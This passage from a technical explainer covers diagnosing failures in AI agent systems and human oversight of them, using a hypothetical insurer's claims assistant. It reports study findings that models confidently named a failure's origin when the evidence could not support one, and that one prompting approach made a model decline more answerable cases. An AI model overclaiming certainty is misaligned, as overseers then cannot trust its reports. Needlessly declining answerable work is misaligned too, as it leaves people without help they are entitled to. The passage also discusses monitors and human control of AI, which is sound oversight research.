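Only a rerun carries out the test in the definition. The engineer restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, corrects that step and lets the system continue. She then compares the failure rate with that of unchanged reruns. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should provide this evidence or use a method validated against it. Several programs already rerun agents. DoVer, for example, edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no program that reports how closely the restored system matches the original.

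Copies restored from a saved state can agree with one another and still differ from the original run. In one test, researchers saved 24 states of an environment in which a tool sometimes fails at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when the tool failed, and adding it removed every difference. The final results never differed in this test, so it is unclear how much such a mismatch would matter in practice.

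An exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, so the insurer would have to compare failure rates over many reruns. It would also need a test copy of the system with the payment tool disconnected, because otherwise each rerun could pay the customer again.

### Which results share a test set

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for automatically built systems and the second for Magentic-One.

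| Source | Method | Test set | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, one step at a time | Who&When, 184 runs | 15–26%, 7–9% |
| Jin and colleagues | ReCast | Who&When, 182 runs | 45%, 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Who&When, probably 91 runs | 52%, 36% |
| Barke and colleagues | AgentRx with GPT-5 | Own set, 170 runs | 36–83% |
| Wang | AgentTrace | Own set, 550 invented cases | 95% |

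Only the three results on Who&When are roughly comparable, and they don't show whether ReCast is better than a strong model with a simple prompt. Jin and colleagues tested a different GPT-5.6 model, Luna, on the same runs as ReCast, but it scored only 32% and 19%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods tested.

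AgentRx's test set includes 44 Magentic-One runs from Who&When, with new labels. In one run, the agents recovered from the mistake labeled decisive in Who&When and failed because of a later one. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that AgentRx scored 23.6 points higher than simple prompting, but on an earlier version of the test set with 115 runs.

Most high scores for tracing failures come from tests on artificial faults. ReCast scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a collection of runs into which researchers had inserted one error each. It had trained on other runs from the same collection.

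### When the records are not enough

Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) and warn that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. Zhu and Pu used *TelemetrySuffBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, to measure which parts of a run's log matter. They generated 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones. In each faulty run, one component chooses a valid reference to the wrong record. A later component looks up the reference, a tool successfully updates that record, and a final check fails.

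With the complete records, five recent models detected nearly every failure and named the right step in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then reduced the records to general fields that OpenTelemetry's conventions can express, removing the content of decisions. The models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the right step in more than 0.5% of runs. In 99% of cases they chose the later step where the symptom appeared.

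In a second test, Zhu and Pu removed one kind of information at a time:

| Removed from the record | Right step, from worst to best model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40–100% |
| Which reference the component chose | 0% |
| What each reference meant, and the retrieved documents | 9–66% |
| Tool inputs and changes of state | 81–100% |

The zero is partly a result of the design, because the faulty runs come in pairs that become identical once the choice is missing. But content also mattered for 218 unplanted failures from the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). The models found the right step in 10% to 24% of those runs with the full text, and in none without it.

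Zhu and Pu also used the pairs to test whether models report when they can't identify a failure's origin. They gave the models records that fitted two origins equally well, so the only right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. When the records were otherwise detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out alternative origins before naming one reduced this to zero for Claude and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no difference to the other two. It also increased the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined from 24% to 34%.

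An insurer that uses a model to diagnose failures should let it answer "unresolved" and have a person confirm any other answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends both.

### Wrong payments after an index rebuild

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on Monday the loading job rebuilds the insurer's document index with version 2 of the embedding model, but the orchestrating program still uses version 1 to convert customers' descriptions. The two versions' lists of numbers are not comparable, so the search often misses the exclusion for slow leaks, even though it still returns two well-formed clauses for every claim. The language model then reports slow leaks as covered, and the payment tool pays for them.

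At 2 a.m. the supplier happens to update the hosted language model. On Tuesday afternoon, reviewers who grade a sample of claims find too many payments for slow leaks. An engineer first makes sure that the graders are right. She then has two suspects, the new index and the new language model, and these records can separate them:

| Record | If the index is at fault | If the hosted model is at fault |
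|---|---|---|
| Embedding version in the index's build log and on each search | The versions differ | The versions match |
| Identifiers of the retrieved clauses | The exclusion is missing | The exclusion is there |
| Saved prompt and summary | The summary fits the clauses supplied | The summary contradicts them |
| Claims from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. | Already wrong | Still right |
| Clauses on the reviewers' screen | Often irrelevant | Relevant |

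The three hours between the two changes are especially useful because the assistant handled about 2,500 claims in that time with the new index and the old language model. If the insurer had kept only response times and error messages, both explanations would fit the records.

To confirm the cause, she reruns 100 of the wrongly paid claims in a test copy of the system, first with the current index and then with Sunday's. If 94 are wrong in the first test and 3 in the second, the rebuild caused most of the errors. If nobody kept Sunday's index, she can put the correct clauses into the saved prompts and send those to the hosted model. If the summaries are then correct, the model wasn't the cause.

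The index rebuild doesn't appear in any customer's trace because it was a separate job that ran before the claims arrived. A method that examines one run at a time can at best identify the search step. The engineer can get from there to the rebuild only if each search span includes the index's build number.

### Whether a failure has a single origin

Neither version of the embedding model is defective. The payments would have been right if the loading job had kept version 1, or if someone had switched the orchestrating program to version 2. Both changes pass the test for a decisive step. Choosing the earliest decisive step would mean blaming the rebuild, even if the insurer had planned it properly and someone had forgotten to update the program.

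The definition can also fail to identify any origin. Suppose the language model describes a slow leak as a sudden escape of water, and the eligibility-rule service has a faulty rule that accepts slow leaks. Correcting either fault alone would not stop the payment, so neither is decisive.

Researchers disagree about how to handle such cases. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, and Barke and colleagues choose the first failure without recovery. *LiveGeo* (2026) also requires exactly one primary cause, but tells reviewers not to choose the earliest error automatically. Wang, Wen and colleagues record the earliest deviation that led to the failure, and treat identifying the decisive step as a separate question. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) assigns one primary label, which does not rule out other contributors, and uses a mixed label when several conditions jointly contribute.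 *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows contributing causes alongside a primary one, and lets a case stay contested when two source systems give conflicting accounts of what happened.

Researchers need a single labeled cause for each failure to score a diagnostic method, and a company may need one to decide which team should start the repair. But assigning a single cause to every failure seems to lead to many of the mistakes in automatic diagnosis. The method in *AgentEval* (2026) named the wrong cause in 28% of its cases, and in 41% of those, independent failures had converged at a single step.

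For repairs, a list of contributing causes is more useful than a single cause, because operators can fix any cause whose removal would have prevented the failure. They can choose which one to fix based on speed, cost and the number of other failures the repair would prevent. If either of two faults would have caused the failure on its own, they have to repair both.

After the index rebuild, the fastest repair is to restore Sunday's index. A more lasting repair is to add a check that rejects any search whose embedding version differs from the index's, regardless of which one is out of date. If the insurer restores Sunday's index at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, about 13,300 claims will have gone through the faulty search. The insurer can start rechecking them before anyone determines who was to blame.

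## Displays, alarms and the limits of human attention

The insurer's records showed the mismatch between the two embedding versions from 11 p.m. on Monday, but nobody there knew about it until Tuesday afternoon.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for successful monitoring: the people responsible must have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. The insurer barely met the first condition, because one version number was in the index's build log, the other was in the search spans, and no screen showed them together. An engineer who saw both might still not have known that the two versions' lists of numbers aren't comparable.

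Situation awareness seems to affect performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which people's situation awareness predicted their performance. That count doesn't show how many other studies looked for a link and found none.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about people who watch over automatic systems, writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a plant partly because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

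Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. Manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect, and then can't tell whether the plant's odd reaction comes from the fault or from her own adjustment. She is also slow to recall knowledge she rarely uses, and she lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation. She has less skill and a heavier workload than usual, when an emergency calls for the opposite.

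Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and weighs more factors than she can. She can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how far her judgement can be trusted if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

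The claims reviewers are in a similar position. Before the insurer had the assistant, they decided ordinary claims all day. Now they see only the 1,000 large or unclear ones, and a reviewer hired this year has never decided a $1,400 claim for a burst hose. If the language model were down for a week, the insurer would depend on its longer-serving staff to decide small claims by hand. Bainbridge predicted this problem in industry, where the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators with skills that later generations would not have.

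Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. At the insurer, each reviewer could decide 20 ordinary claims a week from the customer's form alone. These decisions would also supply part of the graded sample the insurer needs to detect errors. Staff can practise only general strategies for unforeseen faults, because no one can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

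Automation can also add work at the busiest moments. According to *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of cockpit design, pilots save effort by programming a complicated approach in advance. If air traffic control changes the approach late in the flight, pilots have to reprogram the computer under a heavy workload or give up much of its help.

### Experiments on the out-of-the-loop effect

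Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the out-of-the-loop effect. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice, handled different shares of the decision-making and then failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from active to passive processing of information. People who had handed over the whole task could still perceive the data, but they understood it less well. An intermediate level of automation, which kept people involved in the decision, reduced this loss of understanding.

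Experiments on automation and awareness have had mixed results. In 1999, Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. They reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* that people recovered worse from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions. But when it had only been choosing between options, their awareness was higher than without automation, perhaps because they had more attention left for the situation.

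*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments and ranked each system by its degree of automation. That degree rises as a machine takes on later stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) or does more of the work within a stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness also fell and people coped less well when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action.

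The claims assistant's summary on the reviewers' screen is analysis, while a recommended verdict would be a choice of action. The insurer could therefore show reviewers the relevant clauses without a verdict, though reviews would be somewhat slower.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that emerge only from the whole. This is a fair objection to relying on the size of the effects, but their direction is easier to believe because it agrees with what Bainbridge described in working plants.

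People pay more attention when they have reason to expect trouble. In the driving study *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), participants had better situation awareness when the automation made errors than in error-free drives, and eye tracking showed that they checked the surrounding traffic more often. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which computer assistance made results worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

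### Adding a person to a good model

A human check can increase errors. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the person.

The arithmetic is simple. If the model is wrong on 2% of claims, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but also overturns 2% of its correct results, the remaining error rate is:

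```
0.02 × 0.4  +  0.98 × 0.02  =  0.0276
```

The reviewer has raised the error rate from 2% to about 2.8%. She would bring it below 2% only if she overturned fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions. The insurer can measure both rates by having a second person grade some of the claims she changed and some she approved. It may still want her to check the $9,000 claims, where a missed error costs far more than a needless correction.

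### Overseeing several agents

Engineers increasingly watch several agents at once. Robotics researchers have a rough formula for how many machines one person can handle. If each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the limit is:

```
(20 + 4) / 4 = 6 agents
```

Six agents take up all of the supervisor's time, and the formula assumes that they need her one at a time. If a supplier's update disrupts all six at once, she doesn't reach the last one for 20 minutes. A failure with a common cause therefore strains the supervisor as well as the system. The formula also assumes that an agent needs attention only when it stops and asks, so it leaves out agents that are confidently doing the wrong thing and don't ask.

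*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that agents weaken operators' mental models of the system, leave them less time to intervene and give them more to supervise. Agents that delegate to other agents raise the pace of activity, which shortens the time between a failure and its consequences. An agent that keeps memories may also behave differently from one week to the next without any declared change, so an operator's experience of it can go out of date. Richard and colleagues do not measure how well people cope with these demands, which would take experiments with human participants, but they warn that a company can't assume it has human oversight just because an operator is present.

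### A display built on the three levels

A screen can at least spare operators some of the work of turning data into awareness. The engineer needs to see the current state, what it means for the people the system serves, and what is likely to happen next. An hour into an outage of the hosted language model, the insurer's main screen might show this:

| Level | On the screen at 1 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Current state | Language model: no replies since noon. Claims waiting: 840. Payment tool: working |
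| Meaning for tasks | Small and large claims: delayed. Hotel payments: unaffected |
| Likely next effects | If the model returns at 2 p.m., 1,680 claims will be waiting and the backlog will clear by about 6:40 p.m. |

The middle row comes from the dependency graph and the list of tasks. The last row depends on two rates. Claims arrive at 14 a minute, and if the assistant can process 20 a minute at full speed, it reduces the backlog by 6 a minute and clears 1,680 claims in 280 minutes. The screen should show these assumptions so that the engineer can set the return time to 8 p.m. and see how the results change.

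Silent failures are harder to display. A green light beside the language model usually means only that it is replying, but a tired engineer may take it to mean that the summaries are right. The insurer could show quality on its own line, such as "last graded sample: Monday, 50 summaries, 1 wrong", and turn the line grey when the sample is more than two days old to show that the current quality is unknown.

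Backups and retries can hide a failure too. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can camouflage a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If the orchestrating program's second attempt nearly always succeeds, claims can keep going through while the supplier's service slowly gets worse. A chart of failed first attempts would reveal this, as would a prominent notice whenever the fallback model is running in place of the main one.

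*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) tested messages built on the three levels with 340 American drivers recruited online. Some participants learned only what an automated car had perceived, others also learned what it meant, and a third group also learned what would happen next. Trust was highest with the first two levels, although participants also reported more mental effort. Higher trust doesn't mean an operator will notice a fault, so the experiment doesn't settle how much the screen should show. But it is a reason to make the forecast of what happens next available on request if the screen is already crowded.

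People with different jobs need different screens. The National Academies define team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their own job requires, so it isn't enough for an engineer to know about a fault that the claims manager has to act on. The manager needs to see which customers are waiting, and the engineer needs version numbers. During an incident, each should also be able to bring up the other's view, because people join and leave at different times and may never have worked together.

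Bainbridge recommends laying out displays so that operators don't have to switch between screens to gather the information for one decision, or to learn about abnormal conditions in a part of the plant they aren't thinking about. She also suspects that a display can be too easy to read. People remember what they have had to think about, so an operator who takes everything in at a glance may learn little about how the process works.

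### Ecological interface design

In ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, engineers display the relations that must hold when a process is working. In a water tank, for example, the level should rise at a rate that matches inflow minus outflow. A good display shows a mismatch as a shape, such as a line that tilts when water is leaking. Operators can then see that something is wrong even if nobody foresaw that fault.

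The claims assistant has a few relations of this sort. Every claim must be somewhere:

```
received = decided + with reviewers + waiting
10,000   ≠ 9,300   + 450            + 200
```

Fifty claims have disappeared between two components, but an engineer watching separate charts of decisions and queues would be unlikely to notice, because each number looks normal. The screen could also show whether the payment records match the bank's statement, and whether the embedding version on each search matches the version in the index, as it must. If the screen had shown the two versions on Monday night, with a red line between them, the night engineer could have stopped the rebuild within minutes.

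The method is weaker for an AI system than for a plant because the water in a plant is conserved, while no equation connects a customer's description of a leak to a correct summary. The insurer can display looser relations, such as the share of water claims paid this week beside the share paid in the same week last year. A difference between the two may have a cause other than a fault, such as a hard frost.

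### Alarms: rates, groups and priorities

Bainbridge concluded that alarms must watch for rare events because people can't, with alarms on the alarms if necessary. She added that too many flashing red lights confuse operators. Process plants have since adopted numerical limits on alarms. The widely used standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, treats about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator as probably acceptable and about two as the most a person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. The standard reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. Roughly 5% of alarms should have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

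These limits also apply to outages and overloads, where an engineer has to understand each alarm and act on it, but they are a poor guide for alerts about content. The detector in the earlier example raised 418 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. That is 2.9 every ten minutes, so two engineers sharing them around the clock would each be within the limit. But if comparing a summary with a customer's form takes five minutes, 418 alerts are about 35 hours of work a day. The insurer would do better to send these alerts to reviewers as ordinary work, and to send the engineer an alarm only when their number is well outside the normal range.

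One fault can set off many alarms. When the language model stops replying, claims pile up, the rule service goes idle and payments fall, so the engineer may get four alarms in a minute. A program can use the dependency graph to group them. It puts an alarm at the top if nothing that component depends on also has an alarm, and collapses the rest underneath. At Cloudflare in November 2025, engineers first tried to repair a storage service that was failing because of the proxy. A grouped display would probably have put the proxy first.

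Grouping can also conceal a second fault. If the payment tool's credential expires during the model's outage, the program will attribute the missing payments to the outage. To limit this, the program can hide only the alarms that the upstream fault explains. A model outage would explain a lack of new payments, for example, but not rejected ones. The program should also bring back any alarm still active ten minutes after the upstream component recovers.

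An alarm's priority should reflect the potential harm and the time left to prevent it. An outage of the payment tool should have high priority because families can wait only three hours for a hotel. An expired credential for the model can have lower priority because customers with small claims can wait two days. If the orchestrating program starts to approve claims without a summary, a person would be too slow to respond, so ordinary code should halt the payments and then call the engineer.

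### Assistants that query telemetry

Several companies sell assistants that let an engineer ask about telemetry in plain language and receive a chart or a summary. These could help someone who is working at 3 a.m. and has forgotten the query language.

The tests in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, which describes a system built at IBM, give an idea of the errors. A language model had to send each of 351 requests to the right specialised agent, and it chose correctly 94% of the time. That sounds good until one learns that a program that always chose the most common agent would have scored 82%. The agent that writes database queries produced a valid query for 86% of 1,164 test questions, but only 58% of its queries matched the expected one exactly. Some of the others were equivalent to the expected query. The remainder are the dangerous ones, because a valid query for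 the wrong data returns a perfectly normal chart. (The questions came from general databases, so the rates for telemetry may differ.)

Another agent decides which traces to keep. It completed 22 of 30 test scenarios, and when it applied a policy, it picked the best sampling method in 5 of 9 cases. A poor choice can discard evidence that an engineer will want later, so there is good reason for the system's rule that the agent ask before acting.

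The assistant itself also had silent failures. The prompt for the chart-drawing agent included an instruction to leave out a formatting mark that the next program required, so the pipeline as deployed would have produced no charts with current models, while still returning successful web responses. On one hosting service, the model behind a different agent ignored the results of its tools and repeated the same call until it reached a limit. An earlier evaluation, which counted successful web responses, would have missed both defects. The researchers scored the answers but didn't test whether operators who use the system find faults sooner, so its benefit to them is unknown.

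An assistant is especially risky when it shares a cause of failure with the system it describes. If the insurer builds the assistant on the same hosted language model, it will be unavailable during the supplier's outages, when the engineer most wants it. A silent failure would be worse. If the model misclassifies slow leaks as sudden escapes of water and the engineer asks whether Tuesday's decisions on leaks looked normal, the assistant could check a hundred wrong decisions and report nothing unusual. A model from another supplier would help with the outage, but it might still make some of the same mistakes.

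People also tend to believe a summary over the underlying evidence. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a central warning display falsely announced an engine fire. Although researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available, almost all the pilots shut down an engine. An incident summary in fluent English is likely to be at least as persuasive as that display.

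Bainbridge described a similar problem with computer-generated displays. Operators may come to depend on them and then lose them in an emergency. She called it ironic but sensible to use directly wired displays for the most important readings and software displays for the details. The insurer can keep half a dozen charts drawn by ordinary code, without a model, and show the underlying query and records beside every answer from the assistant. Its engineers can work through one incident a month without the assistant.

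### Testing what operators know

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures awareness more directly than asking engineers whether they feel well informed, which is a poor test because people don't know what they have missed. The researcher freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks quick questions about the situation, then compares the answers with the simulation's true state.

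For the claims assistant, the trainer could stop the hosted model in a test copy at noon, let the engineers work until 1 p.m. and then freeze everything. Three sample questions, one for each level, with their answers:

1. Perception: how many claims are waiting for the language model? (About 840.)
2. Comprehension: which customers can the insurer still serve normally? (Families who need a hotel.)
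3. Projection: if the model returns at 2 p.m., when will the backlog be gone? (At about 6:40 p.m.)

An engineer who answers only the first question correctly has read the screen without understanding it. If the insurer compares two displays, and engineers answer 60% of questions correctly with the old one and 80% with the new one, it needs about 80 answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test. Eight engineers could provide these by answering ten questions with each display, although answers from the same person aren't fully independent.

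SAGAT has limits. Its questions show engineers what matters, so they may start to memorise queue lengths. It also favours those with good memories, because the screens are blank when they answer. An engineer who has forgotten a number but can find it in five seconds may do just as well in practice as one who remembers it.

Drills test whether anyone notices a fault without a prompt. A colleague injects a fault into a test copy of the system without telling the staff when, and records when an operator first says that something is wrong. An alarm on an unread screen doesn't count. The results have to include the faults that nobody found, because leaving them out makes detection look faster than it was. If operators detect the fault in seven of ten drills, after 6, 9, 12, 20, 35, 50 and 90 minutes, and the other three drills run for four hours without detection, the median is about 43 minutes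 for all ten drills but 20 minutes for the seven alone.

The easiest test is to have each engineer write down, before a planned fault, which components and customers it will affect, and then compare the lists with what happened. For a fault in the language model, most of the insurer's engineers would once have listed the rule service and the payment tool. The test would have shown that reviewers also made more mistakes, and the team would then have found the summary that a developer had added to the reviewers' screen.

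### Who watches what

No single person can do all this monitoring. Gaube and colleagues divide it into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people look at many outputs together and change the system, the task or the organisation. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts. A division for the claims assistant could look like this:

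| Layer | People | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reviewers, engineer on call | Single claims, alarms | Correct a decision, halt payments |
| Systemic | Engineers and claims managers | Graded samples, drift, appeals by type of claim | Change the prompt, the rules or the model |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Refusals by customer group, reasons given to customers | Require a correction or suspend a use |

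The layers have to pass information to one another. Suppose a reviewer finds three claims in one morning in which the model has classified a slow leak as a sudden escape. She can correct those three claims, but only the systemic layer can fix the cause. If her screen has no button for reporting a pattern, the information will probably not reach that layer.

Gaube and colleagues add two conditions for intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. The intervention must also be feasible at that moment. The engineer on call may have permission to halt payments but hesitate if doing so also stops the hotel payments. A separate switch for each task would make her more willing to act. Pay tied to a target of 100 claims a day can make a reviewer less willing to intervene, because it gives him a reason to accept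 the model's reading quickly.

The framework came out of a 2025 seminar, and its developers applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These trials tested whether the template is practical. They don't show that it reduces harm, which is Gaube and colleagues' own criterion for effective oversight.

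Regulators of physical plants ask for much the same. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI with the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines. Under its four principles, operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff in them, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and continuous testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes, with AI included in their incident plans. People remain responsible for safety. The advice about failsafes would also suit an insurer, though it wasn't written for one, because a company that can't run without its AI assistant will be slow to switch it off.

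### Whether people can keep pace

Many researchers doubt that people can monitor fast AI systems at all. At 14 claims a minute and two minutes per claim, the insurer would need 28 people reading at any time, around the clock, to see each decision before payment. Vigilance fails within half an hour at this sort of work. Gaube and colleagues, who generally favour human oversight, accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

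One reply is that oversight doesn't require seeing every decision. The National Academies describe operators "on the loop", who aren't expected to catch an error before it happens but can switch the automation off or change how it behaves. This limits how long a fault lasts, but the first customers are still harmed. The approach therefore suits errors the insurer can later correct, such as an underpayment, better than a transfer to a fraudster.

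Another option is to slow the system down where speed matters little. The overnight hold on small payments does this, and an agent that negotiates repairs could wait for approval before it signs anything. Competition may make companies unwilling to add such delays, and approvals lose their value if people grant them all day without reading what they approve.

Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

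The sceptics are right about the review of individual decisions at the insurer's volume, and more reviewers would not change that. Their argument is much weaker when applied to people who watch samples, totals and trends, because 50 graded summaries take the same time to read whether the assistant handles 20,000 claims a day or 2 million. Those people still can't find a fault that affects one claim in 10,000, and they need someone with the authority and time to act on what they find.

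## What suppliers, users and authorities tell one another

The insurer's staff can inspect everything the insurer runs, but the language model runs on a supplier's machines. The staff can't see when the supplier changes the software around the model, how close the servers are to capacity, which faults the supplier already knows about, or which other companies the supplier depends on. The insurer's records wouldn't show, for example, whether its main and backup suppliers rent machines in the same data centre.

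The supplier lacks information too. It can't judge whether a summary of a leak is accurate, because it never sees the invoice or the customer's later complaint. Suppose it updates the model on Monday night and the model starts to describe slow leaks as sudden escapes of water. By Thursday the insurer's reviewers know about the errors, but the supplier doesn't, and the reviewers may not know about the update.

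### Five channels between companies

| Channel | What the insurer learns | What it doesn't learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version notice | A model or feature has changed | Which claims will come out differently | Before the change or on the day, if the supplier sends one |
| Status page | Many customers have an outage | Whether the answers are right | Minutes to hours after the start |
| Contract | What the supplier has promised to disclose | What is happening now | At signing |
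| Shared trace identifier | Which of the other company's records belong to a claim | What those records contain | At once, but the records come only on request |
| Incident report | Cause, duration and repair | Faults the supplier hasn't found | The same day to several weeks later |

Version notices cover deliberate changes that the supplier considers worth announcing. None of Anthropic's three faults in August 2025 came from a new model, so a customer watching only for new model names would not have detected them. Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version of a model, which postpones planned updates but doesn't stop the supplier from changing the servers that run the model.

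A supplier's status page is a poor way to detect an outage, because the insurer's own programs will record ten failures within a minute of the service going down. The page is more useful for confirming that the fault is at the supplier, which saves engineers from searching their own system. It seldom helps customers find out that a supplier is short of machines. They usually learn this when replies slow down or the supplier starts refusing requests, so the insurer should chart response times and refusals.

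Contracts determine what information passes through the other channels. A supplier could keep a promise of 99.9% availability even if every summary was wrong, because the promise covers only outages. The insurer could ask for 30 days' notice of a new model version, a warning within a day of any known fault in the quality of answers, and a list of the data centres and subcontractors behind the service. A small customer may not get these terms from a large supplier, and even a supplier that agrees to them can't report a fault it hasn't noticed.

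Incident reports are the most detailed source, but they usually arrive last. Cloudflare published its account of the November 2025 outage the same day. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults included a repair made 38 days after the first fault began, so customers waited at least that long for the account. It took longer partly because Anthropic's faults were silent and overlapped, which made them harder to diagnose, but silent failures are also the ones customers are least likely to discover on their own.

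### What NIST found about missing information

At the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues repeatedly heard that the companies that build models and those that use them don't share information well. Attendees asked what should be reported up and down the chain, and when. Developers often don't know how customers use their models unless a customer keeps track and tells them. Attendees also struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases, because someone has to check whether the company can monitor each new feature before staff start using it.

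Attendees also didn't know where to report strange behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. The reviewed literature describes the lack of a central body for reporting flaws, and each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. Some attendees thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. A small rise in refusals for one group of policyholders would probably never make the news, and no single customer could detect it from her own letter.

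Attendees mentioned that companies lack incentives to report incidents, and the review also cites trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits as reasons for not sharing information. Privacy law can also limit sharing, since activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. A supplier may also have promised its business customers not to share their data.

The workshops didn't measure how often missing information makes a failure worse. Rao and colleagues cite one experiment in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. This is the result one would expect, though it comes from only one team.

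Customers could help a supplier detect rare faults sooner by sharing their findings. Suppose a fault in the hosted model spoils 1 summary in 10,000. An insurer that grades 50 summaries a day would find a spoiled one about every 200 days. If 100 similar customers graded at the same rate and sent their findings to the supplier, it would learn of one about every two days. The supplier could then look for what the cases had in common, such as a group of servers, which no customer could see.

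### Agents that work across organisations

Sharing gets harder when agents from different companies deal with each other directly. In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues sort such deployments into three tiers by the least amount of common governance that an operator can assume:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | Its own agents handle a claim |
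| Federated governance | Several organisations, by agreement | Its agent and builders' agents trade quotes on a shared platform |
| Open environments | No central authority | Its agent looks for builders on the public internet |

In the first tier, the insurer can change or stop any agent. On a shared platform it can withdraw its own agent, but it needs an agreement to see a builder's records or have a builder's agent stopped. On the open internet it may not know whose agent it is dealing with, so protection depends on public infrastructure and collective action. The framework is meant to help an organisation identify its tier, choose controls that work there, and recognise what it can't control alone.

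This question is useful before connecting an agent to anything. Operators have to ask it about each connection, because the same repair agent could use the insurer's own database, a builders' platform and the open web on a single claim. The insurer's own agents would also fall into the first tier even if a supplier hosts the model they run on, so the insurer can have full authority over its agents without having full knowledge of the model.

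Reid and colleagues present their analysis of risks and controls as a selection weighted by current evidence. They deliberately leave out cases in which the people behind an agent break the rules they agreed to, such as a builder who hides an incident to protect his reputation. Such a builder may be an insurer's main concern.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The law can require companies to disclose some of what they don't volunteer. The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety-related parts of regulated products (listed in Annex I) or systems for certain sensitive uses (listed in Annex III). The sensitive uses include assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling claims for kitchen floors. Suppose the insurer also sells health insurance in Europe and has built a system on the hosted model to set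 premiums.

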